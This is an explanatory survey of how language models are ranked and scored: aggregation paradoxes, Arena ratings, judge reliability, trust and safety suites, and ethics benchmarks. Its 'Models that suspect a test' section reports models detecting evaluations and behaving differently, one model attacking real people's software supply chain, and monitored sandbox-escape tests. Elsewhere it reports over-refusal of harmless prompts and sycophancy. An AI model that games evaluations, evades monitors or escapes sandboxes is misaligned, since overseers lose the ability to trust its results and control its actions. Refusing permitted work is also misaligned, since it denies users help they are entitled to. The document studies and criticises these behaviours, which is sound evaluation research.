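Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat the tests as voters and the models as candidates. This lets them apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. Consider any rule that uses only the order of the models on each test, and that must produce a complete ranking of three or more models whatever those orders are. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

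- No single test always decides the result.
- If every test puts A above B, the final ranking does too.
- The final order of A and B depends only on how each test orders A and B.

Mean win rate meets the first two conditions but not the third. A simple alternative is majority voting between each pair of models, which meets all three but may not produce a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found a cycle among three models on a test of formal logic. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and answer length. They searched through combinations of metrics and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

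Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but those found in real tests may follow a pattern that prevents cycles. Majority voting cannot produce a cycle if the models can be placed in a line, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and in 1,426 of them (41%) this condition held for all 57 subjects. It therefore makes sense to check for this pattern before choosing a rule.

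The theorem doesn't apply to averages of raw scores, because they use the size of each gap between models, but Zhang and Hardt show that these averages can be unstable too. Replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones shrinks the gaps between models without changing their expected order on that test. It can still change the overall ranking, because the test then has less influence on the average. Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive changes of this kind in seven benchmarks. They could reverse the order of 11% of pairs of models on GLUE, whose tests mostly agree, and 54% on OpenLLM, whose tests often disagree. Across the seven benchmarks, instability had a correlation of 0.96 with disagreement between tests.

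The 54% is an extreme case, because the search could randomise up to about 99% of a test's answers, which almost removes the test. When at least half the answers had to stay unchanged, the search could still reverse 13% of pairs on OpenLLM. The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, for benchmarks that use mean win rate. But on more than half of these benchmarks, adding lower-ranked models could move one of the leading models by at least half the length of the ranking.

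The trade-off has been observed, not proved, but the reason for it is fairly clear. A benchmark whose tests disagree measures a wider range of things, but its ranking depends more on the rule for combining scores, whereas if all the tests agree, the rule hardly matters and one test would have done nearly as well. Neither averages nor win rates remove that dependence. Stanford CRFM, the centre behind HELM, reports mean scores on its newer Arabic leaderboard, which avoids reversals like the one above but makes the ranking depend again on how widely each test's scores are spread.

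### Ratings from human votes

Chatbot Arena ranks models by votes from the public. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use for sports. On the site's scale, the chance that a voter prefers A to B, leaving out ties, is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

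where R is a model's rating. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of votes. Unlike a plain win rate, the rating takes account of how strong a model's opponents were. It also covers pairs that nobody has compared. If A wins two votes for every one that B wins, and B does the same against C, the formula implies that A would win four for every one against C.

The ratings are sound only if the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that private testing broke this condition. Companies could enter several unnamed versions of a model and publish only the rating of the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The highest-rated version probably owes part of its rating to luck, as happens when developers reuse a test set.

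As a test, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, picking the best of 20 versions added about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points for picking the best of ten.

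LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It objected that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would vary. It estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect fades as new votes arrive. It attributed the 17-point gap between the identical copies to ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped.

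The last reply misses the point, because picking the highest of several noisy ratings turns noise into an advantage. The argument about new votes is stronger, because votes cast after a model's release are not selected in this way. An 11-point advantage is also small, equivalent to winning about 51.6% of votes against an equal opponent. It matters mainly in the first weeks, when a new model gets the most attention. LMArena promised to mark a model's rating as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes, if its developer tested more than ten versions at once.

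The two sides also disagree about what counts as inflation. The simulated versions differ in quality, so part of the 50 points comes from choosing a model that voters actually prefer. LMArena regards that as a service to developers and users, while Singh and colleagues worry that developers end up fitting their models to the Arena's voters. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they increased the share of Arena data in one model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that this benchmark consists of 500 fixed prompts graded by a model, not by voters. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

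### When more questions do not help

Human votes are slow to collect, so many benchmarks use a model as the judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, September 2026) showed that this adds a kind of error that a longer test cannot remove. If a judge gives higher scores to one model's style, for example, adding questions only measures that bias more precisely.

Anand measures reliability as the share of the variation in models' average scores that comes from real differences between the models. If each judge grades each answer once, then

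reliability = V / (V + Q/q + J/j + R/(q × j))

Here q is the number of questions and j the number of judges. V is the variance between models, Q is the variance from models doing better on some questions than others, J is the variance from judges favouring different models, and R is the remaining variance. The term J/j does not contain q, so only more judges can reduce it.

Suppose V is 4, Q is 6, J is 1 and R is 24. With one judge, reliability is 0.67 for 30 questions and 0.78 for 300, and it can't exceed 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, however many questions are added. With two judges, it reaches 0.78 with only 30 questions.

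To find the real limits, Anand collected 350,000 judgements from nine model judges, which scored answers from 0 to 5. Three of the nine were included to test the method, one of them because it was weak. The table gives the highest reliability that a single judge can reach with unlimited questions. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the minimum acceptable reliability.

| Source of questions | Six current judges | All nine judges |
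|---|---|---|
| Questions selected to separate models | 0.929 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 0.792 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 0.706 |
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 0.600 |

One current judge can therefore be enough on three of the four sets, but MT-Bench needs five to reach 0.8 with 30 questions. The number of judges needed also depends on the scoring instructions. In a matched comparison using eight judges, it fell from 18 to three when Anand replaced his general instructions with MT-Bench's own, which include a ten-point scale and some model answers.

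Asking judges which of two answers is better raises the limit to 0.986, which almost removes it, although this experiment covered only 11 systems. But the judges favoured whichever answer they saw first, which raised a system's win rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points. Researchers can correct for this by showing each pair in both orders, but only 15.9% of the papers in Anand's audit did so.

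Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers. All were smaller than 0.54 points on the five-point scale, the smallest gap that a single judge could reliably detect, and half were 0.17 points or less. Some may still be real, since the threshold comes from Anand's general instructions and his full set of judges. But a paper that reports such a small gain from one judge has not shown that its model is better.

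### Ratings based on a hidden ability

Averages and win rates work best when every model has taken every test, which is rare. Old tests become too easy for new models, and nobody goes back to run old models on new tests. The research group Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

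score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

Suppose model P scores 73% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0, and model Q scores 50% on a hard one with a difficulty of 2. If α is 1 for both, P has an ability of 1 and Q has an ability of 2. Q ranks higher despite its lower score, even though the two models were not tested on the same benchmark. The difficulties are known because other models were tested on both benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

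The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks. Because the program fits everything together, new data can slightly change a model's index even when its own scores stay the same. Developers may report only flattering results, so Epoch tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the index and another built from different benchmarks, across 118 model versions. But models from different years vary so much that two indexes could correlate this closely and still rank the current leading models differently.

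Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Two models with the same index can therefore suit different users.

### How many abilities are there?

Whether one number is enough to compare models is partly a statistical question. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined results on 19 tasks from a public leaderboard of open models. Kearns first used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden factors to explain why scores on different tasks rise and fall together. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Larger models tended to score higher on it, so Kearns suspects that it mostly reflects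 size.

Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model", which adds the assumptions that a model's size influences its abilities and that its abilities influence its scores through an S-shaped curve like Epoch's. This version found three main factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. He sees this as a way to separate ability from size, but all three factors still correlate with size. The S-shaped curve seems to matter more than the assumption about size, since a version with only the curve gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%).

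Kearns also tested whether the abilities he had estimated could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. His method had an average error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The thesis therefore does not establish that models have three abilities, or which three, but it does show that the number of abilities researchers find depends on the shape of the curve they assume. This is a reason to be cautious about any index that assumes there is just one ability.

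### When to publish a profile

A single ranking of two models is safe when one is at least as good as the other on every test and clearly better on some, because any sensible weighting of the tests gives the same order. A single ranking is also reasonable when the tests put the models in largely the same order, or when everyone who uses the ranking has the same priorities.

In other cases a profile, meaning a separate score for each property, is more informative. Suppose model A scores 90 for accuracy and 60 for robustness, while B scores 80 and 75. A has the higher average only if accuracy gets more than 60% of the weight. A hospital and a maker of writing software could reasonably disagree about that weight, and a published rank would not show this disagreement. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* makes a similar point about HELM's own results, using the example of a company that should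 give more weight to efficiency because it puts a model on mobile phones. The problem is worse for composite trust scores, because people disagree more about how to weight the parts.

A profile takes longer to read, and companies can choose to quote only their best scores. A compromise is to publish an overall score alongside a few scores for broad areas. Epoch now does this with separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A leaderboard that gives a single rank can also report the range of weights over which the top model stays first, and show models as tied when the data cannot separate them.

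## Can models be ranked on trustworthiness?

Several organisations publish trustworthiness scores for language models, which usually combine the results of tests of fairness, robustness, privacy and other properties. Trustworthiness is the degree to which relying on a model is warranted, whereas trust is a person's attitude towards the model. People may trust a chatbot that invents references, or ignore a diagnostic program that is right more often than they are.

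### Measuring trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, but 66% used them regularly. Stated trust can therefore differ from behaviour, so researchers also run experiments on reliance. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues set off a fire alarm after a robot had guided people through a building. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just watched it navigate badly.

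Following advice is sensible only when the advice is good. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer a question, see a model's advice and answer again. They calculate two rates:

reliance on the AI = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right

self-reliance = rejections of wrong advice / cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

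Suppose there are 40 cases of the first kind and 20 of the second. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second, gaining 40 correct answers and losing 20, for a net gain of 20. Someone who scores 75% on both gains 30 and loses five, for a net gain of 25, while relying on the advice less.

Both rates describe how people use a particular model, and a more persuasive model could raise reliance without being more accurate. Trustworthiness has to be measured on the model itself, for a stated purpose. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) treats trust as the expectation that a model will meet a particular "contract", such as being accurate or protecting private data. A model can meet one contract but not another, so a general ranking has to combine results on different contracts.

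### What goes into a trust score

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives each model an overall score that is the unweighted average of eight scores from 0 to 100. Higher scores are better. For toxicity, software rates how offensive the model's text is. For privacy, researchers try to extract personal details such as email addresses. For fairness, the model predicts from census data whether people earn more than $50,000, and the researchers compare the results for different groups. The table shows three models from 2023.

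| Test | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 80.0 | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| Stereotypes | 97.6 | 87.0 | 77.0 |
| Text altered by an adversary | 51.0 | 56.7 | 64.0 |
| Unfamiliar styles and facts | 75.7 | 73.6 | 87.6 |
| Misleading examples in the prompt | 55.5 | 81.3 | 77.9 |
| Privacy | 97.4 | 70.1 | 66.1 |
| Machine ethics | 40.6 | 86.4 | 76.6 |
| Fairness | 100.0 | 77.6 | 63.7 |
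| Average | 74.7 | 72.5 | 69.2 |

Llama 2 leads GPT-3.5 by about two points when all categories have equal weight. Doubling the weight of machine ethics lowers Llama 2's score to 70.9 and raises GPT-3.5's to 74.0. GPT-3.5 takes the lead once machine ethics has about 17% of the total weight, up from 12.5%. A hospital worried about patient records might double the weight of privacy instead, which would extend Llama 2's lead to five points.

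Equal weights also favour some properties over others. Three of the eight tests concern robustness, so robustness makes up 37.5% of the total, while privacy, with one test, makes up 12.5%. If the developers had merged the three robustness tests into one, they would have changed these weights without discussing them.

The mix of prompts within a test also affects which model looks more trustworthy. DecodingTrust includes both ordinary prompts and prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on the ordinary prompts but worse on the provocative ones, because it followed the misleading instructions more precisely. Llama 2's perfect fairness score may be another case of vacuous neutrality, since a model that makes the same prediction for everybody has no gap between groups.

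*TrustLLM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets, covering truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It ranks models on separate topics, which avoids having to decide how much each topic should count towards an overall score. It also tests for excessive caution, and the smallest Llama 2 model refused 57% of harmless prompts. A test suite without this check can reward a model for refusing requests it should answer.

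Huang and colleagues list transparency and accountability among the dimensions of trustworthiness but do not score them. Both depend heavily on what the developer does, such as disclosing training data or correcting faults that users report, and nobody can measure that by prompting a model. A person deciding whether to rely on a product would still want to know how its developer behaves.

### Grades and legal requirements

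AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons launched in December 2024, has a narrower, more precisely defined scope. It measures how often a system gives unacceptable answers to prompts about 12 hazards, including violent crime, suicide, hate and unqualified medical or legal advice. Half of its 24,000 prompts are secret, and an ensemble of models grades the answers. MLCommons then compares the system's share of unacceptable answers with that of a reference system built from openly available models.

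| Grade | Unacceptable answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of all answers |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and three times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate |

If the reference rate is 2%, systems with rates of 1.1% and 2.9% are both graded "good", while one with 0.9% is "very good". Broad grades keep buyers from reading too much into small differences, except near the boundaries between grades. At launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was graded "very good" and GPT-4o "good". No system was graded "excellent".

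An overall grade can hide a weakness on one hazard, so MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard. With 12 hazards of 1,000 prompts each, 120 unacceptable answers give an overall rate of 1%, whether they are spread evenly or all concern suicide. The prompts are single questions without jailbreaks. When MLCommons added jailbreaks in a trial version in October 2025, safety scores fell by about 20 percentage points on average across 39 text models. Refusals count as acceptable, so a system that refused every prompt would be graded "excellent".

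*COMPL-AI* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) translates the principles behind the EU AI Act into technical requirements and selects benchmarks for them, with scores between 0 and 1. Researchers from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI developed it, and they found no adequate benchmark for some requirements. Reuters reported in October 2024 that Claude 3 Opus had the highest average of the models tested, 0.89, and that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 for discriminatory output.

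Mapping tests to a law gives a reason for including each test, which DecodingTrust lacks. But an average summarises legal duties poorly, because strong cybersecurity does not make up for unlawful discrimination. A pass mark for each requirement would suit the purpose better, though somebody would have to justify each mark. The scores also depend on the developers' interpretation of the Act, so a high score does not establish that a model complies.

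### Do safety scores measure general capability?

If more capable models do better on every test in a trust suite, the suite may rank them mainly by capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this for a range of safety benchmarks. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, put the tests on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that varied most between models. They used this sum, which accounted for 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score.

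| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Using the facts given | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preferring stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Not guessing from stereotypes | −0.37 |
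| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour on all of these, so the last line means that more capable models were more sycophantic. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, and by that standard TruthfulQA is as much a capability test as they are. Ren and colleagues worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer trains a larger model and presents the resulting gain as progress on safety.

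The choice of metric can matter as much as the topic being measured. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, one measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, but the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, had a correlation of 0.96. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on yes-or-no questions their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. The Brier score is useful for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, but differences between models mostly reflect accuracy.

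Safety training is unlikely to be the whole reason that larger models score better, though they may receive more of it. Ren and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.70 between TruthfulQA and capability among base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The correlations would probably be lower among the few leading models that buyers usually compare, because the models studied ranged from 0.5 billion parameters to well over a hundred times that size.

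Trustworthiness may also depend partly on capability. A medical chatbot that can't identify drug interactions is untrustworthy even if it is honest and fair. A correlation with capability is therefore a fault in a benchmark that claims to isolate honesty or fairness, but not in one that measures whether people can rely on the answers. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't validate a benchmark either, because random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

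Desai and colleagues also found later that BBQ's accuracy score correlates with reasoning, which supports the warning. The pattern isn't universal. GPT-4 was the most capable of the three models in the DecodingTrust table, but it came last.

### Models that suspect a test

All these scores assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, an assumption that has become harder to defend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. One such test was an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend when it has an opportunity to do otherwise. In 96% of episodes, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

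The figure does not mean that the model was sure it was in a test, or that it behaved differently as a result. A careful model might consider the possibility and then act as it would have anyway. But the figure does make good results less informative. If a is the share of episodes in which the model suspects a test, then

observed rate of bad behaviour = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

where r₁ is the rate when it suspects a test and r₂ the rate when it does not. Suppose a model behaves badly in 10 of 500 episodes, or 2%, and suspects a test in 480 of them. It may behave badly 2% of the time in both situations. Or it may never do so when suspicious and do so in half of the other 20 episodes. If users' requests made it suspicious only 10% of the time, the first model would behave badly in 2% of real cases and the second in 45%.

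Evaluators can look separately at the 20 episodes in which the model suspected nothing, but even if it behaved well in all of them, its true rate of bad behaviour in such cases could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Those episodes may also be unusual in other ways, for example because the task was too simple to arouse suspicion or gave little opportunity for harm.

Some evidence suggests that models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic had an investigator with access to Mythos 5.2's internal activity review transcripts from its behavioural tests. In 43% of them, a judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that these figures don't measure whether the choices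 were better or worse, or by how much. It recommends aiming for *evaluation invariance*, meaning that a model acts the same way whether or not it believes it is in a test. Evaluators can check for this by suppressing the internal signals associated with suspicion and repeating the test.

Differences in how often models suspect they are being tested also complicate rankings. If model A scores better than model B but suspects tests more often, its lead may come from better behaviour or from better detection of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute over this between Anthropic and AISI. Both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested in a set of security scenarios, but they disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

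Models do not always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believes that nothing is real. This is sensible because a model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulations is dangerous. Test scores are therefore not a simple upper limit on how well a model will behave in use.

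Some tests instruct a model to misbehave and measure whether it can, so the results depend less on its tendency to misbehave. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure is more useful for judging the monitor. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all episodes, which is the more useful figure for judging how often an instruction to escape succeeds.

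### Argued judgement instead of a score

Companies also assess trustworthiness by writing an argument and asking outsiders to criticise it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about the danger that its models might act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. These include claims that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the harm from their known faults is probably low, and that severe unknown faults are very unlikely. The evidence for the last of these includes experience with earlier models and the results of behavioural tests. The report rates the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in the previous edition, and lists undetected evaluation awareness among its limitations.

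METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that Anthropic had trained them well or had strong safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

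A score cannot show why a model's risk is low. If risk is low because the model has good intentions, the conclusion may also hold for a more capable successor with the same intentions. But if the model merely lacks ability, that conclusion could be wrong for the next release. Ren and colleagues found that greater capability often raises safety scores, but a more capable model can do better on TruthfulQA and still be more dangerous.

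Expert reviewers can also use evidence from outside tests. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It said it was more confident of this because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed.

The weakness of this approach is that outsiders cannot repeat the assessment as they could rerun a benchmark, so they must trust the reviewers and the information they received. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had far more access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*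 (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The conclusions can also be vague. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, without saying in advance what result would count. He still thinks most of the decisions are good. METR and Anthropic disagreed over one such threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards cannot develop while they depend on judgements that outsiders cannot examine. She is also dissatisfied with existing scores, because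 it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

Expert reviews are better suited to deciding whether a model is safe enough for a particular use than to ranking models. A "low" risk rating applies to one company's models and is based on that company's evidence and definitions. To compare that rating with another company's "low", reviewers would need similar access to both companies and a common definition of the harm.

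## Is there a correct answer against which ethical quality could be scored?

DecodingTrust's average includes a score for machine ethics, which assumes that moral questions have answers a test can mark as correct. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark of how ethical a model is. Their argument has five steps:

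- A benchmark needs a ground truth, meaning answers that count as correct.
- Surveys cannot supply one, because they record what people say, which may not be what is right.
- Moral dilemmas cannot supply one either, because philosophers design them to have no agreed answer.
- Philosophers dispute whether moral facts exist, so researchers cannot take such facts for granted.
- Even if moral facts exist, no test set can cover all the rare situations that a model will meet.

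### What people say and what is right

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. For example, the car might either hit five pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 1.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, according to *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*. People most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They also tended to save people of high social status over those of low status.

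Some of the researchers behind the site then helped propose that self-driving cars should make such choices by a kind of vote, using the public's answers. LaCroix and Luccioni object that what people prefer does not establish what a car ought to do. If developers scored models against these answers, a model would gain points for saving the rich at the expense of the poor. Official rules can also contradict the survey. *How does the method change what we measure?* describes a German government commission that ruled out considering individual characteristics, such as age, in these dilemmas.

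The objection is sound, but a further moral premise can connect survey results to what is right. One such premise is that cars on public roads should follow rules that most of the public accepts. Relativism supplies another. As *The Relativistic Car* explains, a relativist thinks that an action is right for the members of a society if most of that society believes it is. A national survey would then be good evidence of what is right in that country, though a global average would not. The Moral Machine found three cultural clusters, and people in the Western one more strongly preferred to save the larger group.

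*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* proposes a more cautious approach, which treats public attitudes as evidence to weigh against moral theories. Designers could then keep the preference for saving more lives and reject the preference for saving people of high social status as prejudice. Researchers have to defend whichever premise they choose as a moral claim, because survey results cannot justify it.

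### Dilemmas without agreed answers

Most people say they would pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Most also say they would not push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this too would kill one person and save five. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on total well-being, generally recommends both. Kant's ethics forbids pushing the man, because that would use him merely as a means.

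In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that philosophers compare moral dilemmas to find out what explains people's intuitions, and that using them as an answer key is a category mistake. He holds that a dilemma has no right answer by design, though it is more accurate to say that it has no *agreed* answer, since a utilitarian thinks the footbridge case does have a right one. LaCroix accepts in a footnote that dilemmas could serve as tests if utilitarianism were known to be the correct theory. No moral theory is known to be correct, so a test designer who marks one answer as correct is taking a side.

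### Is agreement on clear cases enough?

The ETHICS dataset avoids dilemmas. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, collected over 130,000 examples that they considered clear-cut. Breaking into a building counts as wrong, for instance, even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. They avoided divisive subjects such as capital punishment, had crowdworkers relabel most of the examples, and discarded those with too little agreement.

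| Part of ETHICS | What the model decides | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality, short | Whether an action was clearly wrong | 4 of 5 workers |
| Commonsense morality, long | Whether the writer of a Reddit post was in the wrong | 95% of at least 100 votes |
| Justice | Whether a claim about fair treatment is reasonable | 4 of 5 workers |
| Deontology (duties) | Whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable | 4 of 5 workers |
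| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits someone's behaviour | 3 of 3 workers |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant | Majority of 7 workers |

Agreement among four out of five workers is weaker evidence of consensus than it sounds. If the public were evenly split on a question, at least four of five randomly chosen people would still agree 37.5% of the time. With a 70–30 split, they would agree 56% of the time. The filter therefore works well only if the writers produced few contested examples.

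The writers and workers came from the United States, Canada and Britain. When Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers in India to label the short commonsense examples, the majority answer matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspect many mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings. This suggests that agreement on simple cases extends beyond one culture, although all the workers were English speakers on the same website.

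In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as philosophers, relabelled 100 examples from each of three parts of the ETHICS benchmark. They disagreed with 19% of the utilitarianism labels and judged that 17% of the examples in that part needed more context. In the deontology part, 18% could be answered just by knowing what is physically impossible. These are mostly faults of construction that better editing could fix, and the disputed utilitarianism labels concern which of two events is more pleasant, which is not really a moral question. A more serious criticism is that the parts do not test the theories they are named after. Utilitarians also care about rules and character, and many think that well-being involves more than pleasure.

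Broad agreement supports the modest claim that a model can identify what most people in certain groups consider clearly wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar claim when they describe their models as predicting "widespread moral judgments". Broad agreement does not prove that the judgments are correct, since many past societies broadly accepted slavery.

Agreement also does little to help rank the best models. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), three people relabelled each of 500 ETHICS examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority between 88.3% and 88.9% of the time, a difference of about three examples. Some mismatches are not obvious errors. All three people thought it reasonable for a seller to say he deserved a customer's recommendation for a nice truck, while the three leading models did not.

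### Do moral facts exist?

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. *Moral realists* believe in moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion, so "murder is wrong" could be true even in a society that approved of murder. *Non-cognitivists* think that moral claims are neither true nor false. According to one version, emotivism, someone who says "murder is wrong" is expressing disapproval, much as a crowd does by booing. *Error theorists* think that moral claims are meant to state objective facts, but that no such facts exist, so the claims are all false.

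LaCroix and Luccioni do not say which view is right, but they argue that anyone who offers a benchmark of ethics assumes that realism is true and that researchers can discover the moral facts. If emotivism is correct, a benchmark can measure only how well a model matches people's attitudes. If error theory is correct, the moral claims in the benchmark's answer key are all false.

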